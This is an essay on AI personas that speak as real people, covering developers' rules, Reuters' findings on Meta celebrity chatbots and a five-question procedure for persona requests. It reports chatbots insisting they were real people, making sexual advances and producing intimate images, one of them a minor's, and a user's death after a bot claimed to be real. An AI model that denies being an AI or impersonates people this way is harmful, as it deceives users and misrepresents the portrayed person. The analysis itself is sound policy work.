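The accounts differ slightly when an operator orders the model to do wrong, for example by inventing the paediatrician's endorsement of a brand of cot. If only companies have obligations, the model should refuse because its developer must not help the operator to wrong her, and the developer should have trained it accordingly. If the model has its own obligation, it should refuse even if the developer never thought of the case. Warning her behind the operator's back, which the model might also seem to owe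 her, would require much better evidence than refusing. From inside a conversation, a model usually can't see the contract or find out what she agreed to last week, and it may have misunderstood a proper instruction. It can refuse to invent the endorsement without being sure of any of that.

If the false endorsement has already gone out, the model can do little to repair the damage under either account, because it may not remember the conversation and has no money. The companies have to find the customers who heard the endorsement, tell them it was false, and pay her for any harm it did.

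## What do AI companies' own rules tell a persona to do?

Whether a model would refuse to invent the paediatrician's endorsement depends mostly on how its developer trained it. Developers publish two kinds of relevant rules: descriptions of how the model should behave and policies on what customers may use it for.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) is a set of behaviour rules with sample conversations. OpenAI trains its models to follow it but says they don't yet do so fully. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly added rules for conversations with teenagers. Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published for its model Claude on 21 January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude uses this document during training to criticise and revise its own answers.

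A usage policy is part of an AI company's contract with its customers, and a customer who breaks it can lose access to the model. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's policy took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy has a version dated 17 December 2024. Meta and Character.AI run platforms where the public can build personas, so they also need rules for those users.

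A customer can break an AI company's usage policies with an instruction that the model is meant to follow. In one of the Model Spec's samples, a customer has named its bot Fred and doesn't want users to know that it runs on GPT-4. If a user asks, the model is supposed to answer that it isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. OpenAI comments that the model should follow such requests without policing the truth, but that a customer who misleads people this way may be breaking the usage policies. A ban in a usage policy may therefore do nothing for a portrayed person until somebody complains.

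### Who can give the model instructions?

The Model Spec ranks instructions by where they come from, in what OpenAI calls the chain of command. (OpenAI calls the operator the "developer", because operators develop software with its models.) From the top, the order is:

1. Root rules, which come from OpenAI and which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System rules, which also come from OpenAI but can vary between products or with the user's age.
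3. The operator's instructions.
4. The user's instructions.
5. Guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can change. Someone who asks for a realistic pirate, for example, has implicitly allowed swearing.

When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-level one. OpenAI places many of its own defaults at the operator's or user's level, so an operator can switch them off with an explicit instruction.

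This list doesn't include the portrayed person. Suppose the actor who licensed her voice for cooking advice hears that her persona has been endorsing political candidates, and she calls it and tells it to stop. The model treats her as a user, so the operator's instructions outrank hers. Sending it the licence wouldn't help, because uploaded files, quoted text and search results have no authority by default under the Model Spec. Even if the operator had put the licence in the persona's knowledge base, the model should treat the terms as information unless the prompt includes an instruction to obey them.

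An operator can easily get the model to follow the licence's limits by writing them into the prompt. In one of the Model Spec's examples, which closely resembles the actor's case, an operator sets up an assistant for a recipe app. When a user asks for the latest sports news, the model steers the conversation back to cooking, although the prompt doesn't mention sport. But the model does this for the operator, who wanted a recipe assistant. If the operator of the actor's persona later tells the model to chat about anything, the model will no longer follow the actor's limit.

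Anthropic's constitution similarly names three "principals", the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh. According to The Decoder, they are Anthropic, operators and users. Anthropic generally gets the most trust and users the least, though an operator can't turn Claude against the users it is serving. OpenAI listed the same kinds of parties (itself, operators and users) when it explained its approach in March 2026. The person whose voice the model is using is not a party in either system.

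### How much do people outside the conversation count?

Both companies ask their models to consider outsiders. When an instruction is unclear, the Model Spec tells the model to consider what the operator, the user, OpenAI and third parties would plausibly want. It also has rules that protect outsiders directly. Those on private information, creators' rights and hateful content are root rules, so no operator can remove them. The rules against misleading third parties and gratuitously abusing individuals are defaults, which an explicit instruction can override if it breaks no higher rule.

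If the parenting app's prompt only says to answer questions about sleep as the paediatrician, it is unclear whether the operator wants the persona to invent opinions for her. She obviously wouldn't want that, which is a reason to read the prompt narrowly. A prompt that says to give a firm recommendation every time leaves much less room for interpretation.

In another of the Model Spec's sample conversations, the operator tells the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action. When a user asks what it believes, the model says it is against the policy and argues the case in the first person. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction but generally gives operators broad latitude here. That is defensible for an invented bot, since the slant is the operator's own. If the bot has a real professor's name, the same answer falsely quotes the professor, and the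 Model Spec has no separate rule for that case.

The professor's best argument would come from the rule on factual errors, which lets the model say untrue things where a reasonable user wouldn't expect the truth, such as in role-play. A father asking a named doctor's persona about his baby does expect the truth, so calling the conversation role-play shouldn't excuse an invented recommendation. That seems a good reading of the rule, but the rule is only a default, so an operator could override it with an explicit instruction.

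In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to care about people who aren't its principals. If Claude negotiates for someone, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. This guidance doesn't fit a portrayed person well, because the paediatrician, unlike the other side in a negotiation, isn't there to speak for herself, and Claude is speaking as her.

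### Permission and disclosure

None of the three big developers forbids a model outright from speaking as a real living person. Their rules depend on permission, disclosure, or some mixture of the two.

| | Using a real person's identity without permission | What permission changes | Claiming to be human |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No likeness or voice that could confuse people about authenticity, and no impersonation | Lifts the ban on the likeness or voice | Wrong by default, but an operator can override the default |
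| Anthropic | An older policy barred impersonation that falsely attributes content or misleads people about its origin | Lifted that ban | Never, to a user who sincerely asks |
| Google | No undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive, whether the person is living or dead | Nothing stated | No passing off AI content as purely human work in order to deceive |

OpenAI's rule on likenesses applies only if the operator lacks consent and the result could confuse people, so a clearly labelled replica of someone who never agreed may comply. Google's rule is looser because it doesn't mention consent, and an operator can satisfy it by disclosing the impersonation. A label is no defence under publicity law, so an operator could follow both companies' rules on impersonation and still lose in a California court.

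Anthropic's older policy came closer to the law by exempting anyone with "consent or legal right". But it covered only false or misleading attribution, so it too might have allowed an openly labelled persona.

OpenAI's policy is stricter about professionals than most licences are. Operators may not offer tailored advice that requires a licence without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", and may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials. The paediatrician's persona risks breaking both rules. She lent her voice and writings but sees none of the answers, so she is hardly involved in the advice. And because the persona speaks as a doctor, in a doctor's voice, it is likely to imply that it has a doctor's credentials unless it keeps making clear that it doesn't.

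The Model Spec also tells models that can produce speech to use only the preset voice that the operator or user selected. A user therefore shouldn't be able to switch the model to Scarlett Johansson's voice halfway through a call. The model may still vary its tone and pace as much as a human speaker could, which, read literally, would allow an impression like the one Ula Hedwig gave of Bette Midler. The rule also doesn't cover an operator that sends the model's text to another company's voice clone.

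WIRED reported in October 2024 that Character.AI's terms forbade users to impersonate any person or entity. The company relied on its impersonation rule when it deleted the chatbot of Jennifer Ann Crecente. Yet celebrity personas remained easy to find. In the child-safety groups' 2025 tests, chatbots named after Timothée Chalamet, Chappell Roan and Patrick Mahomes had inappropriate conversations with adults posing as children. Character.AI's chats include a notice that the character is not a real person and that users should treat what it says as fiction. This may stop some users from being fooled, but Chalamet hadn't agreed to be portrayed.

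### Denying being an AI

Anthropic has the clearest rules on disclosing that a persona is an AI. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its instruction that Claude should never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another AI persona. Operators can't override this. The word "sincerely" leaves room for role-play, since a user who has asked Claude to play a human detective already knows the answer when they ask the detective whether he is human. Anthropic's usage policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, also bans customers from using results to convince someone "that they are communicating with a natural person when they are not".

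OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec also tells models not to pretend to be human, but only by default. An operator could in principle order a persona to insist that it was the real actor. But OpenAI's usage policies forbid deceit and impersonation, and the Model Spec ranks compliance with the law above the operator's instructions, so the European Union's disclosure rule should override such an order within the EU. Anthropic's flat prohibition is better because the model can apply it without working out which country the caller is in.

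Meta's internal standards were much weaker. Reuters reported on 14 August 2025 that they placed no restriction on chatbots telling users they were real people. One Meta chatbot, "Big sis Billie", was a variant of a persona the company had created with Kendall Jenner in 2023. It told Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment after a stroke, that it was real, and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died of his injuries. Meta said that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner". That was true of the later version and answers a complaint Jenner might have made, but it does not address Wongbandue's belief that Billie was a woman he could visit.

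A persona that admits it is an AI helps the user more than the person it portrays, because the father may still believe that the advice comes from the paediatrician. None of these rules specifically requires the persona to add that the paediatrician has never said anything like it.

### What Reuters found on Meta's platforms

Meta's policy for other companies using Llama 4, the downloadable models it released in April 2025, forbids impersonating anyone without consent, authorisation or legal right. It also forbids presenting the models' output as human.

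On 29 August 2025, Reuters published Jeff Horwitz's *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*. Horwitz found dozens of these chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, including versions of Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Users made many of them with Meta's tool, but a Meta employee made at least three, including two Taylor Swift "parody" bots. People had interacted with that employee's chatbots, some of which were invented characters, more than 10 million times.

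Reuters tested the chatbots over several weeks. The chatbots often insisted they were the real actors and singers, and they routinely made sexual advances and suggested meeting in person. When asked for intimate pictures, chatbots of adult celebrities produced photorealistic images of them in bathtubs or lingerie. When the tester asked a chatbot of Walker Scobell, an actor who was then 16, for a picture of him at the beach, it produced a lifelike shirtless image.

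Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the tools should not have made intimate images of the adults or any pictures of child celebrities. He blamed the lingerie pictures on a failure to enforce Meta's policies and said the employee had made the chatbots for product testing. Meta's rules also prohibited "direct impersonation", but Stone said celebrity characters were acceptable if the company had labelled them as parody. Reuters found some without the label. Meta deleted about a dozen chatbots, some of them labelled, shortly before the story appeared. Stone declined to comment on the removals.

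Reuters gave no rate, so we can't tell from its test how often ordinary users met this behaviour. But the test does show that enforcement was only part of the problem. A companion that flirts in Swift's name while insisting that it is Swift isn't a parody, because it makes no comment on her. If labelling it a parody is enough to make it one, the rule against impersonation protects almost nobody. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, doubted that the chatbots would qualify for the exception in California's publicity law for work that is entirely new.

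The celebrity voices that Meta had licensed were also used in sexual role-play, so in practice a celebrity's persona could appear in such scenes with or without a licence.

Companies can tighten their rules quickly when the people affected are powerful enough, as OpenAI did for Sora after Hollywood studios and actors' unions complained (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Unlike Scobell and Swift, most of the academics in Grammarly's Expert Review have no agents to make such complaints.

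### What the rules leave out

All these rules deal mainly with people who never agreed to the use of their identity. Where the rules mention consent, they treat it as something an operator either has or lacks. They don't address how a persona should behave when the person has licensed their identity.

A model also can't verify that a licence exists. When a user supplies a document to translate or summarise, the Model Spec tells the model to assume that the user has the right to provide it. Extending that assumption to personas would help honest operators who hold a licence, but it would also help dishonest ones, since anyone can write in a prompt that Taylor Swift has approved the persona.

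The rules also don't tell a model what to do if a valid licence and the operator's prompt disagree. Under the chain of command, the model should follow the prompt unless doing so would break the law or one of OpenAI's higher-ranking rules. If the model notices the conflict, it can't tell the portrayed person, because the Model Spec forbids it to act as a whistleblower. That limit is reasonable, but these rules give the person no other way to learn what the persona has said.

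The companies' rules don't treat performers separately from their characters. A rule against hateful content that covers disability might stop Darth Vader from mocking a player's stutter, but it wouldn't stop him from giving an opinion on a subject that James Earl Jones had always refused to discuss.

It is also unclear how a persona should stop using the borrowed voice. If someone talking to the cooking persona mentions suicide, a root rule requires the model to offer support and point to help, but doesn't settle whether it should do so in the actor's voice. The actor might hate that, or she might be glad that the caller heard a voice they trust. Under a default in the Model Spec, the model shouldn't change the way it speaks during a conversation unless someone asks, so an operator that wants the ordinary voice to take over needs to arrange that beforehand.

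The rules also don't require a persona to stop by any date, even if it speaks as an actor whose five-year licence has run out. OpenAI's Model Spec already has a suitable rule, but it was written for models acting as agents, for example to book travel or spend money. These models need an agreed scope that sets which tools they may use, how much they may spend and when they must ask for approval. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope.

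## How should a persona weigh the person it portrays against the user?

The portrayed person has no place in the chain of command under the developers' rules, so a model has little guidance when that person's interests conflict with the user's.

A retired Olympic swimmer licenses her name and voice to a coaching app for adults. The persona may explain technique, plan training, encourage people and tell stories from her career. The licence excludes endorsements, politics, romance and medical advice. The persona bases what it says on a record she has approved, which consists of her two books, a training manual and thirty interviews. In 2009 she served a three-month ban after testing positive for a stimulant, which she blamed on a cold remedy. Newspapers covered the ban, but it does not appear in the approved record.

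Most requests cause no conflict. A man whose hips sink when he swims front crawl wants her advice, her manual contains it, and the operator gets a satisfied customer. When interests do conflict, there are four main positions on whose interests the persona should serve.

### Follow the licence and nothing more

On this view, the persona does what the licence allows, refuses what it excludes, and makes no further guesses about what the swimmer would like. The approach is attractive because the people who can best judge her interests have already done so. She knows which subjects embarrass her and how much money would make up for it, which is information the model lacks. The operator can also plan around written terms, but would struggle to sell a persona that kept adding new restrictions.

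Legal theory has a more ambitious version of this idea. The law obliges fiduciaries, such as trustees and lawyers, to act for someone else's benefit. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, describes Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel's view that even these duties are only default contract terms, which the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained over them. But applying this view means going beyond the text of the licence. The swimmer's licence doesn't mention parody, so the model would have to work out what she and the operator would have agreed about it.

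Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that someone acting for another person has implied authority to do what they reasonably understand a task to require. Someone told to send a document by overnight mail can choose the courier, but can't spend $150 if the limit is $100. By the same reasoning, a persona with permission to coach in the swimmer's voice can joke about early mornings but can't announce that she is coming out of retirement.

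The main weakness of the licence-only position is that most difficult requests fall into gaps like these, where following the licence requires the judgement the position was meant to avoid. It also offers nothing to people who never signed a licence, such as the academics in Grammarly's Expert Review.

### Treat her as one affected third party

A model could instead give the swimmer the same consideration it gives anyone else its answers might hurt. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) takes roughly this approach to people who aren't giving Claude instructions. This approach doesn't require a contract, so it protects obscure academics as well as film stars, and the persona can still be useful.

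It also corrects a bias in how companies build these systems. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that affect people besides the user, and they describe a "single-user assumption" behind the technology. The standard chat format has one role for human input, and training optimises the model's answer for whoever fills it. Other people have no role, even if the conversation is about them.

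The swimmer, however, isn't in the same position as other people affected by a conversation. *TrustMI* (2026), which studies how far assistants trust their users, gives the example of a tenant who wants help writing to the landlord to complain about a neighbour. The assistant knows the neighbour only through the tenant's account, which is a real risk to the neighbour, but the landlord will read the letter as the tenant's side of the story and can ask the neighbour for theirs. If the persona says in the swimmer's voice that she always hated her coach, the listener has no reason to ask for her side, because the statement already seems to come from her. A system that speaks as the person it might harm therefore needs a stricter standard than ordinary consideration.

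### Act as her loyal representative

The persona speaks as the swimmer, so perhaps it should work for her. Tech Policy Press describes digital twins as able to teach, advise and negotiate on behalf of their human "principal", the term in agency law for the person an agent acts for. A loyal representative would say what she would want said and stay quiet when she would.

The best argument for this is that the real person's identity is what makes the persona valuable. *His Name, Their Judgment* (2026), discussing personas of dead experts, observes that a recognisable identity can lend significance to advice that other people produce. Many apps can explain a tumble turn, but people pay for this one because the explanation seems to come from an Olympian. It is reasonable to ask anyone who borrows her authority to use it as she would.

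But an agent in the legal sense acts under the principal's control, and the swimmer has no control once a conversation starts. She could try to supervise the persona from a distance, but Kolt (2026) warns that the usual ways of controlling an agent, such as incentives and monitoring, might not work on AI agents that operate at great speed and scale. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that a human agent owes undivided loyalty to one principal, while an AI agent's behaviour is shaped by its user and the companies that train, host and build it, which leaves out the swimmer.

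Full loyalty to her would also be bad for users. It could lead the persona to praise her sponsor's wetsuits, belittle her old rivals and deny the 2009 ban, while users believed their coach was working for them. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law doesn't yet have adequate tools for dealing with hidden parties of this kind.

### Put the user first

Most writers on AI loyalty side with the user. Lange argues that companies owe fiduciary duties to long-term users of their assistants, including a duty not to put third parties' interests above those of users. The duty comes from how the companies design the product. An assistant that seems attentive and concerned encourages people to rely on it, but they can't see the training or instructions behind it. Erickson (2026) similarly argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that chatbots that act like advisers should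 be held to the standards of doctors and lawyers.

In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies behind AI agents, starting in fields such as health and finance. Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act would forbid agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* asks whether tests could show that an agent's decisions are free from undue influence by third parties. Under that definition, the swimmer whom the persona portrays could herself be an undue influence.

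The case for the user is even stronger with a persona than with an ordinary assistant, because people have an extra reason to trust a famous voice. After six months, a user may have told the swimmer's persona about his weight, his injuries and his divorce. He probably clicked through the terms of service without the legal advice the swimmer had when she signed her contract.

Loyalty to the user can't give him a right to other people's words. A devoted solicitor still may not forge a witness statement, however much it would help the client. As Riedl and Desai put it, the principal's authority never supersedes the law. Genasci Smith and colleagues also limit the duty of loyalty to tasks the user has delegated, and a user can't delegate the task of stating the swimmer's political opinions because those opinions never belonged to the user.

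### A procedure for difficult requests

Hospital interpreters manage a similar conflict. They speak in the first person as the doctor and must not add their own opinions. When they need to speak for themselves, for example to clear up a misunderstanding, they refer to themselves as "the interpreter" so the patient knows who is talking. A persona can similarly step out and answer as the underlying AI assistant, without the borrowed name and voice.

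This removes much of the conflict between the four positions. The help the user gets should depend mostly on his interests, and what the persona says as the swimmer should depend mostly on hers. A model can apply this using five questions.

1. **Is the request within the law and the licence?** If it is unlawful, the model should refuse in any voice. If it is lawful but outside the licence, the persona can't answer as the swimmer, though the assistant may still be able to help.
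2. **Would a reasonable listener take the answer as her own statement, endorsement or promise?** Nobody would think that of a stopwatch reading, but they would of "I never lift weights before a race." Promises are easy to miss. If a user invites her to his first competition and the persona says "I'll be there", it has made a promise that she has never heard of.
3. **Does the approved record support the answer?** If it does, the persona can give the answer as hers. If the record contradicts it, the persona shouldn't. If the record doesn't cover a minor point, the persona can offer ordinary coaching advice and mention that she hasn't written about it.
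4. **How bad would a mistake be, and could anyone undo it?** This includes mistakes that hurt the user as well as those that misrepresent the swimmer.
5. **Can the user get the same help if the model steps out of the persona?** Usually he can, because few facts depend on whose voice delivers them.

The order of the questions matters less than it seems, because the persona skips to the fourth when there is a threat to someone's life. Most requests for coaching pass the first three so easily that the user never notices them.

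The licence's limits will normally be in the operator's prompt, but sometimes a limit will arrive another way, such as in a chat message that claims to come from the swimmer. Under Anthropic's approach to unverified instructions, Claude should be wary of those that would loosen its behaviour but can be less wary of those that ask for more caution. A persona could therefore accept an unverified request to stop discussing her divorce, but not an unverified message saying she now allows flirting.

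For the third question, it helps to keep unsuitable material out of the model's prompt, because a private remark that isn't there can't slip into an answer. *AI YOU Town* gives its reply generator only approved information that has passed filters and confidence checks, not the person's raw memories.

On the fourth question, Erickson offers some useful considerations: how severe and how likely the harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects only the user or other people too. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require companies to get a user's consent before an agent takes certain high-stakes actions whose errors are severe and hard to reverse. If the persona recommends swimming too many lengths, the user is tired for an evening, but the harm from a false statement about the swimmer's beliefs can last much longer. In *Social Media Clones* (2025), people worried about "impression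 transfer", in which a clone's behaviour changes how others see the person it copies.

### Six requests

#### Which goggles should I buy?

The licence excludes endorsements, so the persona should not name a brand of goggles, because the user will assume the swimmer recommends it. If she has a sponsor that competes with that brand, the persona could also put her in breach of that contract. The persona can still pass on the tip in her manual that goggles fit if they stay on for a moment without the strap. To discuss brands and prices, the model should step out of the persona and compare a few pairs. If the operator earns a commission on any of them, the model should say so, whichever voice it uses.

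The case is harder if he asks what she wore in her Olympic final. The persona can state that historical fact if the record contains it, but if the app then shows a button for buying the same pair, the answer becomes an advertisement. In a scenario from the University of Cambridge, a chatbot speaking in a dead grandmother's voice suggests ordering from a food delivery service, and her relative comes to feel that they have disrespected her memory. The swimmer is alive, so the operator would also be taking an endorsement she might have been paid for.

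#### Who should I vote for?

The local council is thinking of closing the pool, and one party has promised to keep it open. The swimmer once told an interviewer that every child should learn to swim, but a model shouldn't infer from this that she would support that party. The licence excludes politics, and she may dislike the party for other reasons. The mistake would also be hard to undo, since a clip of her apparent endorsement could spread the night before the election.

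The user's question is still legitimate, so after stepping out of the persona, the model can set out what each party has said about the pool. If he asks for the swimmer's views, it can report her remark about children, with the date, and add that it doesn't know whom she supports. The exclusion stops the app from campaigning in her voice, but it still allows the model to report what she said in a published interview.

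#### Do you feel it too?

Suppose a user who has trained for months with the persona of a real swimmer says he is falling in love with her. If he is clearly joking, the persona can laugh and return to his kick drills. If he means it, the model should drop the persona, tell him kindly that he is talking to an AI, and make clear that the swimmer hasn't been part of these conversations. The operator shouldn't substitute a softer excuse, such as "I'm married" or "I like you too, but the app doesn't allow it," because the first may be false and the second attributes invented feelings to a real woman.

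He wants her, and stepping out of the persona won't give him that. He loses something that matters to him, but the procedure shouldn't try to find a substitute. The operator had no right to offer her affection, and hearing the truth now will probably hurt less than hearing it in another six months.

#### Write a sketch about her

Suppose a user wants a comic monologue in which the swimmer, unable to accept retirement, challenges a duck to a race across the park pond. The licence doesn't mention parody, nobody would take it as a real statement from the swimmer, and the joke is affectionate. If the operator allows some silliness, the persona can perform the monologue.

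Then he asks for a version in which she admits, between insults to the duck, that she took the stimulant on purpose. As a written sketch, this is recognisable satire about a public figure and a real event. If it were spoken in her cloned voice, anyone could cut out the ten-second confession and post it without the rest of the sketch. The assistant should therefore write the sketch but not perform it as her.

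#### My chest feels tight

A man of 52, resting at the end of the pool, tells the persona that his chest feels tight and his left arm aches, and asks whether to finish his last four lengths. The licence excludes medical advice. The approved record is dangerous here because one of her books has a chapter in which she writes proudly about swimming through pain.

The model should tell him at once to stop, get out of the water, alert the lifeguard and call an ambulance. He could die while the model works out a polite refusal, which would be far worse than a complaint that the persona gave medical advice over a false alarm.

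The model also shouldn't spend time choosing a voice. If the app can switch to the ordinary voice instantly, it should. Otherwise, the model should give the first instruction in the swimmer's voice, since an unexplained change of speaker could confuse the user. It can then switch to the ordinary voice. A good licence would expressly say this, but the model should do it even if the licence doesn't. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a set of 47 test scenarios, found a tension between an agent's duty to carry out its task faithfully and its duty to stay within scope. In an emergency, staying within scope is clearly the wrong choice.

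A shoulder that has ached for three weeks is not an emergency, so the exclusion applies as usual. The model can step out of the persona, give general information and suggest a physiotherapist.

#### Were you ever banned?

A user asks the persona directly about a rumour that the swimmer was involved in doping. She would rather not discuss it, and the approved record contains nothing the persona can say about it. The persona may decline to speak for her, but it must not answer no, or claim never to have heard of a ban when the model has that information.

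The assistant should then give the facts: the year, the substance, the length of the ban and her explanation. It should check them against a reliable source if it can, because an invented detail about doping would harm her far more than the true story. It also shouldn't tell the story in her voice with added feelings, because a line like "I was young and careless" would be a confession she never made, even if it might sound sympathetic.

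### What the swimmer cannot demand

No licence to portray a person should override three protections for users: urgent safety information, honesty about being an AI, and truthful answers about that person's public record. Anthropic already stops operators, its paying business customers, from removing the first two, and it would be strange if a celebrity could remove them.

The third needs a boundary. A public record includes results, published statements, court judgments and sporting bans, but not the swimmer's home address or medical history, which she can fairly expect the model to keep private whatever voice it uses. The record can also be wrong or disputed, so the model should include her side where she has given one.

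Declining to answer differs from lying in what the user can do next. If the persona says it can't speak for her about the ban, he knows the question is still open and can look elsewhere, but he has no reason to look if it denies the ban. A lie would also do her little good in the long run, because when he finds the old newspaper reports, he will remember the denial in her voice and may think she is still lying about it.

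She also can't have the persona quietly promote her other interests. If she owns part of a swimwear company, the persona shouldn't keep steering conversations towards swimsuits, even if the operator agrees. And she can't claim the persona's words only when they turn out well. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that if the law always favoured principals, they could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disavow the rest. If the persona correctly repeats a training plan from her manual and the plan injures people, she can't disown it because a machine said it. If the persona invents the plan, the operator should be responsible.

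### Would this make personas dull?

Protecting the real person would make some personas duller. A persona that gave a confident opinion on everything would be more entertaining than one that sometimes admitted that person had never discussed the subject. Frequent changes of voice would also irritate users. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* commits the company to people's freedom to "explore, debate, and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions", and most users would find it arbitrary if a persona kept stopping to explain its licence.

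But the procedure restricts the persona much less than this suggests. The persona can tease a user about his kick, tell the story of the night before her final, invent a ridiculous training game, and argue that backstroke is the noblest stroke if her book says so. It only has to be careful with new claims that people would take as hers. Operators can reduce the interruptions by asking her about likely subjects in advance and adding her answers to the approved record. Spending an afternoon asking her about wetsuits, cold water and triathlons would probably make the persona more charming than letting it make things up.

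The standard should vary by context. For example, a comedian might license a persona that gives absurd opinions and tell the audience so. Listeners then have little reason to take any particular answer as sincere, so most answers are acceptable under the second question.

### Would it suppress satire?

Satire that listeners recognise as satire passes the second question, whether or not the target has agreed to it. Because the law makes exceptions for parody, the lack of a licence doesn't settle the first question. A general assistant can write a savage sketch about the swimmer, a senator or the owner of the company that built the assistant, and the target's dislike isn't a reason to refuse.

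The objection is stronger for deadpan satire, which works because the audience believes it for a moment. A strict model would ruin the joke by announcing it. In text, the model can usually leave the joke unlabelled, because the user knows what he asked for and will decide how to present it. A realistic voice is riskier, since people can share the recording without the request that explains it. Satirists will lose a few good jokes if models keep the most believable false confessions out of cloned voices. That loss seems acceptable, because they can still use an actor, a cartoon or an obviously bad impression.

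The swimmer's coaching app doesn't have to write satire, because Anthropic lets operators restrict Claude to their core use, such as swimming lessons. But an app restricted this way should tell the user that it only does coaching. If it says that jokes about the swimmer aren't allowed, he may wrongly think that she has power over other people's speech.

### Would celebrities get a veto over facts?

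A licence lets the swimmer control who speaks as her, but not what people say about her. Under the procedure, the assistant therefore states awkward facts in its ordinary voice instead of omitting them. She could reasonably insist that the persona never tell the story of the ban in the first person, but she couldn't insist that the assistant deny the story or replace it with a kinder version.

An operator could still give her something close to a veto by restricting the whole app to technique and training, so that neither voice would discuss her past. This is mostly harmless in a coaching app, because the user can find the ban with a quick search. It would be much worse in a politician's persona that offered to answer voters' questions. An operator that invites people to ask about someone's career shouldn't let that person choose which true parts of it the app leaves out. If the politician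 wants an assistant that won't discuss an expenses scandal, the operator should tell users that it is a campaign product before they ask anything.

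## How can a persona's limits be written so that a model can follow them?

The retired swimmer's licence for the coaching app is a contract, written for lawyers who may argue about it years later. The model needs something shorter that tells it what to do in the middle of a conversation. A persona specification is a written statement of what a persona may say and do, and what it does at the limits. The swimmer's could look like this:

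| Field | What it tells the model or the operator |
|---|---|
| Identity and rights holder | The persona uses the swimmer's name and cloned voice. She holds the rights, and her agent handles requests. |
| Permitted purposes | Explain technique, plan training, encourage users and tell stories from her career. |
| Excluded subjects | No endorsements, politics, romance or medical advice in her voice. If one comes up, step out of the persona and answer as the ordinary assistant. |
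| Approved record | Her two books, her training manual and thirty interviews. Don't use the chapter about swimming through pain as advice. |
| Unknown views | Tell the user that she hasn't discussed the subject. Give general coaching advice without attributing it to her. |
| Disclosure | Start each session by explaining that this is an AI version of her. Never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. |
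| Age limits | Adults only. If a user seems to be under 18, drop the persona. |
| Expiry date | Stop using her name and voice on 31 December 2028. |
| Contact | Users report replies through the app. The operator's staff ring her agent about anything urgent. |
| Which rule wins | First, emergency safety, honesty about being an AI and truth about her public record. Then the limits above, then the operator's other instructions, then the user's requests. |

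The model can't enforce every field. It may not know today's date, so the app's software should switch off the voice clone when the licence expires. The app should also check ages at sign-up, leaving the model to catch the occasional child who gets through and mentions, for example, a Year 8 swimming gala.

If the swimmer spoke to the persona, it would treat her as just another user, so she needs another way to change it. The contact field lets her agent reach someone at the operator who can edit the specification the same day.

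Operators should be careful about copying persona prompts. The prompt that *Persistent Personas?* used in its experiments tells the model not to reveal that it is an AI, "even if directly asked". That instruction is reasonable in a laboratory, where nobody is fooled, but it contradicts the disclosure field.

### Rewriting a vague clause

The swimmer's lawyer might want the licence to forbid "anything harmful to her reputation". The clause works in a contract because a judge can hear both sides before deciding what it covers. A model has about a second to decide, and it could apply the clause too broadly or too narrowly. It might conceal the 2009 doping ban because the truth would hurt her reputation. It might also tell a user that she adored her first coach, because that sounds harmless, even though she never said it.

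Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *RoleFUZZER*, use a format that would help. Their role specifications contain a description of the role, its situation and a list of principles. Each principle comes with criteria for a clear breach, a partial violation and full adherence. A tutor who must protect academic integrity, for example, clearly breaches that principle by handing over the complete solution, and adheres to it by giving hints. In the same spirit, the swimmer's clause could become four rules:

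| Rule | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Don't give her an opinion, memory or feeling that isn't in the approved record. | "I haven't written about lake swimming, but here's how people usually prepare for cold water." | "I've always hated lakes." |
| Don't insult a real person in her voice. | Retelling the story in her book of losing to a rival | "She was never properly fit." |
| Don't deny, confess to or explain the doping ban in her voice. | Stepping out of the persona and giving the published facts, including her explanation | "I was young and careless." |
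| Don't mock a user's body, age or disability. | "Your hips are sinking, so let's try a kickboard." | "No wonder you sink at that weight." |

Examples near the boundary are the most useful. "I'd probably love lake swimming" partially violates the first rule, because "probably" softens the invented opinion but the sentence still attributes it to her.

Rules with a condition also need examples of when they don't apply. *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for simulating users, counts a model as failing if it ignores an instruction whose condition has been met or follows one whose condition hasn't. The swimmer's persona should send a man with a tight chest to the lifeguard, but it shouldn't call an ambulance for someone with tired legs.

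These four rules cover less than the original clause. The lawyer can keep that clause in the contract so that the swimmer still has a claim if the persona embarrasses her in a way the rules don't cover.

### How well do models keep to written limits?

Models follow a few clear rules fairly well. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations by giving them an operator's rule and then a user's request that conflicted with it. On average, the models kept to the rule 84.6 per cent of the time. Among the 12 configurations with detailed results, GPT 5.4 scored highest at 98.3 per cent and a Qwen model lowest at 60.4 per cent. Even at GPT 5.4's rate, if 10,000 users each made one request that conflicted with a limit, about 170 would get past it.

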